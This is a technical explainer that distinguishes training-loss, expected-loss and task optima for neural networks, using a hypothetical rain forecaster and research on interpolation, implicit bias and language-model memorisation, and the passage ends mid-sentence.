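# Training loss, expected loss and task performance: three different optima for neural networks

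## What does it mean for a neural network to be optimal?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the first half of a sentence, and returns an output, often a list of probabilities. Training gradually changes the parameters to bring the outputs closer to what the trainers want. A network is optimal if no allowed alternative does better, and researchers apply the word to three kinds of success. A network may fit its training examples perfectly, predict new examples from the same source as well as possible, or lead to the best possible actions in the tasks people use it for. A network can succeed in one of these ways and fail badly in another, and theorems about optimal agents usually assume only one of them.

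### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The entries of these matrices and vectors are the network's parameters. We write θ for all the parameters and $f_\theta$ for the function they produce. Changing θ can change this function, so *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes a network architecture as a parameterised class of functions, which we call $\mathcal F$.

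Training also needs a loss $\ell(f,z)$, a number that grows with how wrong the function $f$ is on an example $z$. For probability forecasts, the usual loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Fleuret's *Loss and risk* gives this loss for estimating distributions. It is called the cross-entropy loss, or log loss, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The loss is 0 if the forecaster was certain and right and 0.693 if they gave even odds, and it rises without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Language models train on the same loss, averaged over tokens (words or fragments of words). This average is also called the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity.

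Gradient descent then lowers the loss. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest, so the algorithm takes a small step of size η the other way, and repeats:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

For large datasets, the stochastic form of the method computes each step from a random subset of the examples. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a full convergence theory exists where $f_\theta$ depends linearly on θ, because the loss surface is then convex (bowl-shaped). The loss surfaces of deep networks are not convex, and the theory for them remains largely open. So we can't conclude that a network minimises a quantity just because it was trained to.

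### Fitting the record

In a hypothetical town, the chance of rain is 0.7 on 99% of days (type A) and 0.9 on the other 1% (type B). A forecaster sees the date and the type of day and must give a probability of rain. Once the type is known, the date gives no further information about rain. The data distribution $D$ is this mix of days and their chances of rain. The training set $S$ is a record of $n$ past days $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Theorists usually assume that these are independent draws from $D$, though this does not always hold.

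The training optimum is the function with the lowest average loss on that record:

$$\hat f \in \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\; L_S(f), \qquad L_S(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f,z_i)$$

$L_S$ is the training loss, which textbooks also call the empirical risk. A network interpolates the data if it fits every training example, so that its training error is zero.

Interpolation alone is easy to achieve and can be worthless. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to an island who must learn to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. Their predictor repeats the recorded verdict if a fruit exactly matches one already tasted, and otherwise predicts "not tasty". It makes no errors on the training set, but because half of all papayas in the example are tasty, it is wrong about half of the new ones.

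The weather forecaster can memorize its training data in the same way. Suppose it stores the dated record and gives rain a probability of 1 on recorded dates when it rained and 0 on all other dates, including those it has never seen. Its training loss is exactly zero. But it rains on about 70% of days, and whenever it rains on a new day, the loss is $-\ln 0$, which is infinite. The expected loss on new days is therefore infinite.

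How much harm the training optimum can do depends on the class of allowed functions. If the forecaster cannot use the date, it can give only one number for type A days and one for type B. The training loss is then lowest when each number is the fraction of recorded days of that type on which it rained, and it cannot be zero if the record contains both a wet and a dry day of the same type. This restriction makes the training optimum much safer, but some risk remains. If a record of 1,000 days includes ten type B days, there is a 35% chance that all ten were wet. In that case the training optimum gives a 100% chance of rain on every type B day, and its expected loss is infinite again.

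Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend preventing overfitting by restricting the class of predictors before looking at the data. They show that minimising training loss over a finite class does not overfit if the sample is large enough for the size of the class. This holds even for the class of all predictors that a C++ program of up to a billion bits can implement, though the sample must be correspondingly large.

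### Predicting fresh days

The population optimum replaces the record with the distribution behind it:

$$f^{*} \in \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\; L_D(f), \qquad L_D(f)=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\,[\ell(f,z)]$$

$L_D$ is the population loss, the expected loss on a fresh example from $D$. We cannot compute it because we don't know $D$, so the standard substitute is the held-out loss, the average loss on examples kept out of training.

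Training loss and expected loss can move in opposite directions. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, fitted polynomials of increasing degree to noisy samples of a cubic curve. The cubic fit had a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on test points, the lowest test error of any degree. At degree 14, the training error was 0.00 and the test error was 778,473.

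Even the best forecaster has a loss above zero. On a type A day, a forecast of $q$ has an expected loss of $-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=0.7$, where it equals 0.611 nats (a perplexity of 1.84, against 2 for a coin toss). The corresponding minimum for type B days is 0.325 nats. Weighted by how often each type occurs, the two give 0.608 nats. This is the irreducible loss, the lowest population loss that any predictor of any form could reach, and whatever a forecaster loses beyond it is its excess loss. (The irreducible part is the entropy of the weather, and the excess is the divergence of the forecasts from the true chances.)

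Sutherland divides the excess loss into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the gap between the irreducible loss and the expected loss of the best function in the class, and more data cannot reduce it. Estimation error is the gap between the expected loss of that best function and that of the function the learning algorithm returned. If the town's forecaster had to announce the same probability every day, its best choice would be 0.702, the overall frequency of rain. Its excess loss would then be 0.0012 nats, all of it approximation error. The memorising forecaster's excess loss is all estimation error, because its class contains the perfect forecaster but the search for low training loss picked another function.

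A short argument ties the two optima together. Since $\hat f$ has the lowest training loss in the class, $L_S(\hat f)\le L_S(f^*)$, and it follows that

$$L_D(\hat f)-L_D(f^{*}) \;\le\; \big[L_D(\hat f)-L_S(\hat f)\big]+\big[L_S(f^{*})-L_D(f^{*})\big]$$

The second bracket becomes negligible with enough data, because $f^*$ does not depend on the sample and so its average loss on the sample converges to its expected loss. That leaves the first bracket, the amount by which the chosen function does worse on fresh data than on its own training set, which is infinite for the memorising forecaster.

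Classical learning theory tries to control the first bracket through the size of the class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) argues that deep learning has shifted the emphasis, because the function a network learns depends jointly on its architecture, starting parameters, optimiser and data. A large network can represent both the memorising forecaster and the perfect one, and the definition of the training optimum does not determine which of them gradient descent will find.

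### Acting well

Most people want a forecast in order to decide something. The language for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards. An agent observes its environment and acts on it; a policy π is the rule that maps what it has observed to the action it takes; a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each action in each situation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. When the expectation runs over the situations that the agent meets in use, that policy is the task optimum:

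$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb E_{Q,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the deployment distribution (the inputs and tasks met in use), $\Pi$ is the class of allowed policies, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at step $t$. The policy appears under the expectation as well as in the maximisation because an agent's early actions help determine which situations it meets later, whereas a predictor's outputs don't affect the fixed data distribution on which its loss is measured.

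Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is a task without the loop, since the weather does not react. Suppose the reward is −0.6 for carrying an umbrella, rain or shine, −1 for getting wet, and 0 for staying dry without one. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is $p$ expects a reward of −0.6 with the umbrella and $-p$ without it, so the best rule is to carry it whenever $p$ exceeds 0.6. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, used nearly the same example, a choice between umbrella and sunglasses, to show that any two-way decision of this kind reduces to a probability threshold. His threshold is 0.25, because his figures treat an umbrella on a sunny day as only a mild nuisance. Meteorologists call this set-up the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learned weather model, traces to Thompson in 1952 and A. H. Murphy in 1977.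 In that model, the best rule for a user depends only on the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents.

A threshold discards most of the information in a forecast. On a type A day, forecasts of 0.61 and 0.99 have expected losses of 0.628 and 1.389 nats, but both correctly lead the listener to take an umbrella. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that, in the cost-loss model in general, a wrong forecast raises the listener's expected cost only where it implies a different action from the true probability. If the memorising forecaster answers 1 instead of 0 on dates it has never seen, its population loss is still infinite, because some of those days stay dry, but its listener now carries an umbrella on every new day and cannot do better.

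A small excess in expected loss can also come with much worse decisions in some cases. Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 on type A days, which is exactly right, and 0.5 on type B days, which adds 0.368 nats to the expected loss on each of those days. Type B days are so rare that the forecaster's overall excess loss is only 0.0037 nats. On a held-out set of 1,000 days, chance alone moves the average loss by about 0.012 nats, three times that excess, so the average would hardly reveal the error unless someone looked at the type B days separately. Yet 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.6, so on every type B day the listener leaves the umbrella at home and loses 0.9 on average instead of 0.6.

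That shortfall from the best possible performance is the policy's regret. (Murphy defines regret more broadly, as the shortfall against some reference policy.) Regret can be an average or a bound on the worst case. Averaged over all the days in the town, the regret is 0.003, but on the worst type of day it is 0.3.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares a neural weather model, ArchesWeatherGen, with the classical ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It uses a year of forecasts for Europe to simulate a farmer deciding whether to protect a crop from frost. At a lead time of 15 days, the two systems scored about equally on a standard measure of probability forecasts of temperature. Relying on the neural model cut the farmer's costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which only severe cold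 kills, but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive crops. The two systems hardly differed in a wind-power task whose costs depended on the whole range of wind speeds. The percentages are illustrative because Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions, but a change of a few degrees in the temperature that kills the crop was enough to reverse which system led to lower costs.

### Objective, distribution and class

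Each optimum depends on an objective, a distribution and a class of allowed functions, and changing any of them can change which function is best. The class mattered when the forecaster lost access to the date, and the objective matters just as much. If the cost of the umbrella rises to 0.8, the best policy is to carry it on type B days only. The constant forecast of 0.702, which led to no mistakes at the old cost, now loses its listener 0.1 on every type B day. The forecaster who says 0.99 on type A days loses the same amount on each of those days, which make up 99 in every hundred. Only the true probabilities lead to the best policy at every cost. This is the best argument for minimising population loss when the eventual task is unknown, and it applies in full to a forecaster that has reached the minimum in a class that contains the true probabilities.

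Theorems about agents rely on the same choices, often without stating them. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, defined a selection theorem as a result about which "type signatures" of agents a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. An agent's type signature covers its components (such as goals, or a world model that can be used to predict the effects of actions), what passes between them, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. Such a theorem may simply state a property of optima without mentioning selection, in which case a separate argument is needed to show that training leads to optima of that sort. Coherence theorems, which Wentworth counts among his examples, show that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if no other strategy dominates its choices. A proof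 about the policies with the highest reward does not by itself apply to a network trained to lower log loss, because it must first be shown how the two optima are related.

### When most days are type B

The distribution is the choice that users are most likely to change without noticing. Suppose they use the forecaster in a region where nine days in ten are type B, the chance of rain on each type of day is unchanged, and the umbrella again costs 0.6.

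| Forecaster | Excess loss in the original town (nats) | Average daily cost, 1% type B | Average daily cost, 90% type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chances: 0.7 on A, 0.9 on B | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.702 every day | 0.0012 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.7 on A, 0.5 on B | 0.0037 | 0.603 | 0.870 |
| 0.99 on A, 0.9 on B | 0.770 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Memorises, answers 0 on new dates | infinite | 0.702 | 0.880 |
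| Memorises, answers 1 on new dates | infinite | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The forecaster that predicts 0.5 on type B days had an expected loss within 0.0037 nats of the optimum in the town where it was trained. In the new region, its average regret is 0.27 a day, ninety times its average in the town, and someone who follows its forecasts does barely better than someone who owns no umbrella. Another forecaster, with 200 times the excess loss, leads to no mistakes.

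The exact population optimum is still optimal after the move, because type B days did occur in the original town, if rarely, and a forecaster with zero excess loss has to be right about them. Near-optimality protects much less, since an excess loss of 0.0037 nats averaged over all days allows one a hundred times as large on the rarest 1%. If type B days had never occurred in the original distribution, even an exactly optimal forecaster could have made any prediction about them. Sutherland gives the example of a data set that lists each person's height in both metres and inches, where one predictor can rely on the first column and another on the second. The two predictors agree on everyone in the population but can disagree widely on data from a different source.

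## Do trained networks fit their training data perfectly, and what follows if they do?

Image classifiers often fit their training sets perfectly, but a simple experiment showed that this explains little about their success. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabelled every training image in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They did not change the architecture, the optimiser or its settings. Nothing in a picture helps to predict a random label, so a network can lower its training error only by memorising.

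The networks fitted the random labels anyway. A small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training set, as it did with the true labels. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve, compared with between 85.75% and 89.31% when trained on the true labels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, and the networks could even fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, Inception fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

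With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy, which classical bounds are meant to limit, was about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the class of functions, the algorithm and the number of examples is the same for true and random labels, so it must allow a 90-point gap for true labels too, which makes it useless. Standard safeguards against overfitting don't explain the much smaller gap on true labels either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images, Inception's test accuracy on the true labels fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

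Noisy data make the difficulty worse. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that if even the best possible classifier is wrong on a fraction $q$ of fresh examples, a network with zero training error must have a gap of at least $q$ between its training error and its test error. More data cannot shrink the gap below $q$. So a proof that such a network predicts well can't work by showing that the two errors are close.

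### Good and bad ways to interpolate

If the hypothetical town's weather forecaster repeats the memorised outcome on every recorded date, its training loss is zero, whatever it predicts on other dates. It can still achieve the lowest possible population loss, 0.608 nats, by announcing 0.7 or 0.9 on those dates according to the type of day. If it instead predicts whatever happened on the nearest recorded date of the same type, it is wrong on 42% of new type A days (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), compared with 30% if it always predicted rain, and a longer record will not help. Answering 0 on every new date is worse still.

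*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls interpolation benign if the excess loss goes to zero as the training set grows, tempered if it settles at a finite positive level, and catastrophic if performance on fresh data becomes arbitrarily bad. In its experiments, deep networks trained until they interpolated noisy data were tempered, while networks stopped early were benign. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) adds that every interpolator stores all the noise in the training labels. Benign and tempered interpolators differ only in how much of that noise affects their predictions on fresh inputs.

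Test error also depends on model size. In the textbook account, it follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, because a model that is too small misses patterns and one that is too large fits noise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the curve past the size at which a model can fit every training example. Test error peaked at that size and then fell again, typically to below the bottom of the U, in a pattern called double descent.

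Their clearest case is a model that classifies 10,000 handwritten digits by adding up $N$ random wave-shaped features, each with an adjustable weight. Test error peaks at $N = 10{,}000$, one feature per example, where the model cannot classify new digits. It then falls sharply as features are added, and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many. At the peak, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it puts enormous weights on features barely present in the digits. Beyond the peak, many settings fit, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), which tends to give a smoother function. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the scaled norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. The second descent therefore depends on the rule for choosing among interpolating solutions, because without one,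 a larger class would only contain more solutions that predict badly.

A two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits showed a similar curve, with the peak near 40,000 parameters, which is the number of examples times the number of classes. By the same calculation, ImageNet would require about a billion parameters, more than many image networks had at the time. Belkin and colleagues concluded that the old U-shaped curve described such networks better, so even in 2018 interpolation was not universal in deep learning.

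The mathematics is clearest for linear regression. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, considered a response that depends linearly on the inputs, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with more input dimensions than examples. Among the weights that fit all $n$ examples exactly, they took those with the smallest norm, which is also where gradient descent from zero ends up. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds this much to the expected squared error on fresh data:

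$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right),\qquad R=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from largest to smallest, and $k^*$ counts the important directions. $R$ is the effective number of remaining directions, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. Fitting the noise changes the weights, but if the change is spread over very many directions in which inputs hardly vary, it barely affects predictions on new inputs. With 1,000 examples, ten important directions and 100,000 minor ones of equal variance, the bracket is 0.02. With only 2,000 minor directions it is about 0.5, and interpolation makes predictions on new inputs substantially worse.

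The ratio of the total variance to the variance in the largest direction must also be small compared with $n$, or the fit may lose the signal along with the noise. For infinite-dimensional data with a fixed covariance, the two conditions are almost incompatible. If the variances fall as $i^{-\alpha}(\ln(i+1))^{-\beta}$, interpolation is benign only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. Both conditions are much easier to meet when the data have finite but very high dimension.

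The linear relationship also matters. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) showed that without it, the minimum-norm solution generally keeps a fixed excess loss over the best linear predictor, even when the covariance is ideal. Benign overfitting has been proved to occur, but the proof relies on the shape of the data and the choice of the minimum-norm solution as well as the perfect fit. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the theory beyond linear regression as far less developed, even for linear classification.

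### Weights that grow for ever

A best-fitting set of weights exists for squared error, but often not for cross-entropy loss. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$, turns it into a probability, and puts every training example on the correct side. Doubling all the weights changes no decision but moves every probability closer to 0 or 1, so the loss falls. An example with a score of 1 in the right direction has a loss of 0.313 nats; at a score of 2 the loss is 0.127, and at 10 it is 0.00005. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so strictly speaking such data has no training optimum, and gradient descent can only bring the loss closer to zero.

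Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n\,w\cdot x_n\ge 1\ \text{for all } n$$

Here $y_n$ is +1 or −1 according to the class of example $n$, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Gradient descent moves toward this classifier, even though the loss has no term for the margin or the norm, because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-\text{score}}$. An example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as an equally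 large one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, only the examples closest to the boundary still affect it, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

This drift is extremely slow. The training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the direction of the weights approaches $\hat w$ only in proportion to $1/\log t$, so the classifier can go on changing long after its training loss has become negligible. Meanwhile, any fresh example that it gets wrong costs more and more, because its confidence keeps rising. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deep network that they trained on CIFAR10 without regularisation:

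| Epoch (pass through the data) | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

On held-out images, the log loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. Stopping at epoch 50 would have given better probabilities, but training longer gave more correct labels.

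With the same data and loss, other optimisers reach zero training error with different boundaries. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each parameter's step separately by dividing it by a quantity to which programmers add a tiny constant for numerical stability. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reviews results in which Adam maximises the same margin as gradient descent if that constant is fixed, but maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight if the constant is left out. Batch size can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proved that on certain data sets, Adam reaches one of these solutions if it uses all the examples at each step and the other if it uses them one at a time. Muon, a newer optimiser that treats weights as matrices, maximises a third kind of margin in the results for linear models that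 *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) surveys. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends such results to a class of nonlinear networks.

Many researchers describe the tendency towards small norms or large margins as a preference for simplicity, and use this preference to explain good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and that they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single function. Simplicity also depends on the chosen description. For example, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, but as a class they have infinite capacity in the classical theory. The objection seems right as a criticism of the general claim that simplicity explains generalisation. Bartlett's theorem does connect a small norm to good prediction,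 but only under strong assumptions about the data, and those assumptions account for much of the result.

### Why pretrained language models do not interpolate

Large language models first learn to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of them cannot fit that text perfectly.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store by training small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on random tokens. Random data have no patterns to learn, so the network must have memorised whatever it can predict. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. The team calculated the amount memorised by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the network's help from the number needed without it. As the data set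 grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Now take a network of 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, and suppose that the general patterns of language leave about 2.5 bits of uncertainty per token. To predict every training token with certainty, the network would have to store the rest:

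$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times 2.5\ \text{bits}}{400\times10^{9}\times 3.6\ \text{bits}}=\frac{37.5\ \text{trillion}}{1.44\ \text{trillion}}\approx 26$$

The network's capacity is about 26 times too small to memorise its training data. Morris and colleagues mention an actual 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, whose capacity is about 1,300 times too small. Even if the larger network used all its capacity for memorising, its loss would fall by only 0.1 bits per token, or about 4%.

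The estimate of 3.6 bits is uncertain because it is a lower bound (gradient descent may miss better solutions) and comes from networks of at most 20 million parameters. Most other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites 2 bits per parameter for facts that appear 1,000 times in training and 1 bit for facts that appear 100 times, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.8 with the random-data method on another family of transformers. The conclusion would hold even if the true figure were much higher. Parameters stored at 16 bits each cannot hold more than that, so the whole network can hold at most 6.4 trillion bits, about a sixth of what it would need.

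A network with no room to store its training examples one by one has to rely on patterns that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained on real text, held-out loss began to fall at the point where the information in the data exceeded the network's capacity, which puts the peak of double descent there. They suggest that this happens because the network has to share information between examples. If training passes through the data only once, every batch is new when the optimiser uses it. The running training loss therefore estimates the population loss, and each step is a noisy step towards the population optimum.

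### Where language models do interpolate

Memorisation varies widely around the average. A network that cannot store 15 trillion tokens can still easily store one novel, and some have. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, had memorised far more of some books than expected. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), one can deterministically reproduce the whole of the first Harry Potter book from the model.

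Repetition is a large part of why models fit some training texts more closely than others. *Hubble* (2025) planted passages, biographies and test questions in the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) confirmed that larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. A model can therefore be close to the training optimum on a famous book but far from it on an ordinary web page.

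Whole training runs can also move toward fitting their data perfectly when fresh text runs short. Repeating the data is already widespread, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied an extreme case with only 200 million tokens. Their better models reached a loss of roughly 5 bits per token. At that rate the text amounts to about a billion bits, which by Morris's figure would just fit into their standard network of 300 million parameters. Repeating the text lowered held-out loss at first and then raised it, and a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. When they made the training optimum harder to reach, by using weight decay 30 times stronger than usual, larger networks again predicted steadily better.

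Moderate repetition does little harm. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that tokens in a second pass were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones. But on a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Of the repeated-data runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher held-out loss.

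Interpolation is easiest in fine-tuning, where developers train a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo3-7B on long written-out solutions, using 51,200 updates in every run. After one pass through 51,200 examples, the model's top guess was right for 75.7% of the tokens in a sample of its training data. After 32 passes through 1,600 examples, it was right for 100%. Loss on held-out solutions rose with the number of passes, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks increased from 17.2% to 38.8%.

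Part of that gain came from finishing more answers within the length limit. The model trained for one pass finished 24% of its answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes. A perfect fit also does not guarantee the gain. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, predicted every sampled training token correctly after 32, 64 and 128 passes, but its benchmark accuracy fell from 22.9% to 18.7% to 12.4% across those runs.

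### What minimal training loss implies

More generally, Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. If the inputs are all 60,000 images, the outputs can be the correct label for every training image and a wrong label for every test image. So some two-layer network with 123,072 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the small Inception, has zero training error and gets every test image wrong.

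Anything that follows from minimal training loss alone must also be true of that network. A theorem with no other premise therefore constrains only a network's outputs on the training examples. It cannot show how the network will respond to a new photograph from the same source or to a new kind of input, or that the network contains a model of anything beyond a list of answers. Stronger conclusions need another premise. Restricting the class of functions is sometimes enough, as it was for the forecaster who could not use the date. For networks large enough to fit arbitrary labels, the premise has to concern the learning algorithm: where it starts, which solutions it tends to find and when it stops. Even then, whether those solutions predict well depends on the data, as in Bartlett's theorem.

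A fine-tuned model that has memorised its examples can nearly minimise its training loss, but very little follows from that. A large language model does not minimise its training loss after a single pass through its data. This kind of pretraining pushes the model towards low population loss, so an argument that the model is optimal has to start from population loss.

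## What must a network get right to reach the lowest expected loss?

For log loss, a short calculation shows exactly what the irreducible loss and the excess loss consist of. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of outcome $y$ after input $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that a network gives it. Adding and subtracting $\ln p$ inside the log loss gives

$$L_D(q)=\mathbb E_x\Big[-\sum_y p\ln q\Big]=\mathbb E_x\Big[-\sum_y p\ln p\Big]+\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_y p\ln\frac{p}{q}\Big]$$

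The first term on the right is the entropy of the outcomes once the input is known. It does not contain $q$, so training cannot lower it. The second is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. It is never negative, because $\ln u\le u-1$, with equality only at $u=1$, and so $\sum_y p\ln(q/p)\le\sum_y(q-p)\le 0$. Both are equalities only if $q=p$ for every outcome. The irreducible loss is therefore the entropy, and the excess loss is the average divergence. A network reaches the minimum only if it gives the true probabilities on every input that occurs.

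For a language model, the input is the beginning of a text and the outcome is the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the excess losses at all positions add up to the divergence between the true and predicted distributions over whole texts. A model with zero excess loss would produce every kind of text, including text with mistakes, exactly as often as its source does.

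This guarantee weakens quickly away from the minimum. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if the loss is ε nats per token above the minimum, a test that reads $k$ tokens can flag the model's text more often than real text by at most $\sqrt{k\varepsilon/2}$. With an excess of 0.01 nats, that limit is 20 percentage points for 8 tokens. It reaches 100 points at 200 tokens, so from there on the bound rules nothing out. The paper's main theorem covers weaker tests, those that a recurrent network of limited size can perform on $k$ tokens. Approximately minimising the loss is enough to defeat all of them.

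Reaching the lowest expected loss doesn't constrain a network's outputs on inputs that never occur. *Position* (2024), a paper on what test loss leaves open in language models, gives the example of a source whose texts are all a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. Two models can both have the lowest possible loss on this source yet continue a prompt that begins with b differently. On inputs that do occur, the optimal probabilities are unique, but many parameter settings can compute them.

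### Three sources of excess loss

Sutherland's estimation error covers the whole gap between the best function in the class, $f^*$, and the function that training returns. The classical account divides this gap at the training optimum $\hat f$. If $\tilde f$ is the function at which the optimiser actually stops and $H$ is the irreducible loss, then

$$L_D(\tilde f)-H=\underbrace{L_D(f^*)-H}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L_D(\hat f)-L_D(f^*)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L_D(\tilde f)-L_D(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

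A richer class of functions reduces the approximation error, and more data usually reduces the estimation error. The optimization error comes from stopping short of the training optimum. It can be negative, as in Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiment, where stopping early gave better probabilities.

Sequence predictors have a further source of error because they use only a limited stretch of the past. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, analysed sources whose hidden state depends on its last $N$ values. Limiting the context to $M$ tokens adds an error that shrinks like $\alpha^{\lfloor M/N\rfloor}$. The value of α is smaller when an observer who starts with wrong beliefs about the hidden state would correct them faster. With α = 0.9 and $N=2$, this factor is about 0.005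 for a context of 100 tokens. They proved that the total error can be made arbitrarily small with enough context, enough data and a fine enough approximation. But their training method is a form of dynamic programming that provably returns near-optimal weights, and no such guarantee exists for gradient descent on deep networks.

### A bound on the average

Let $d(x)$ be the divergence on input $x$, and ε now the excess loss per prediction, so that $\varepsilon=\sum_x D(x)\,d(x)$. No term in the sum is negative, so the share of inputs with a divergence of $t$ or more is at most $\varepsilon/t$. With an excess of 0.01 nats, for example, the divergence can reach 1 nat on at most 1% of inputs. For a single input, the limit is $d(x)\le\varepsilon/D(x)$, which is useless if the input is rare, and almost every long text is rare. If language has about 2.5 bits of uncertainty per token, a typical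 passage of 100 tokens has a probability of around $10^{-75}$. A network can therefore have a tiny excess loss and still make practically any error on a given prompt of that length.

The same sum limits the loss on a new distribution. Suppose that inputs now come from $Q$ instead of $D$, but that the chances of each outcome after a given input stay the same. Then

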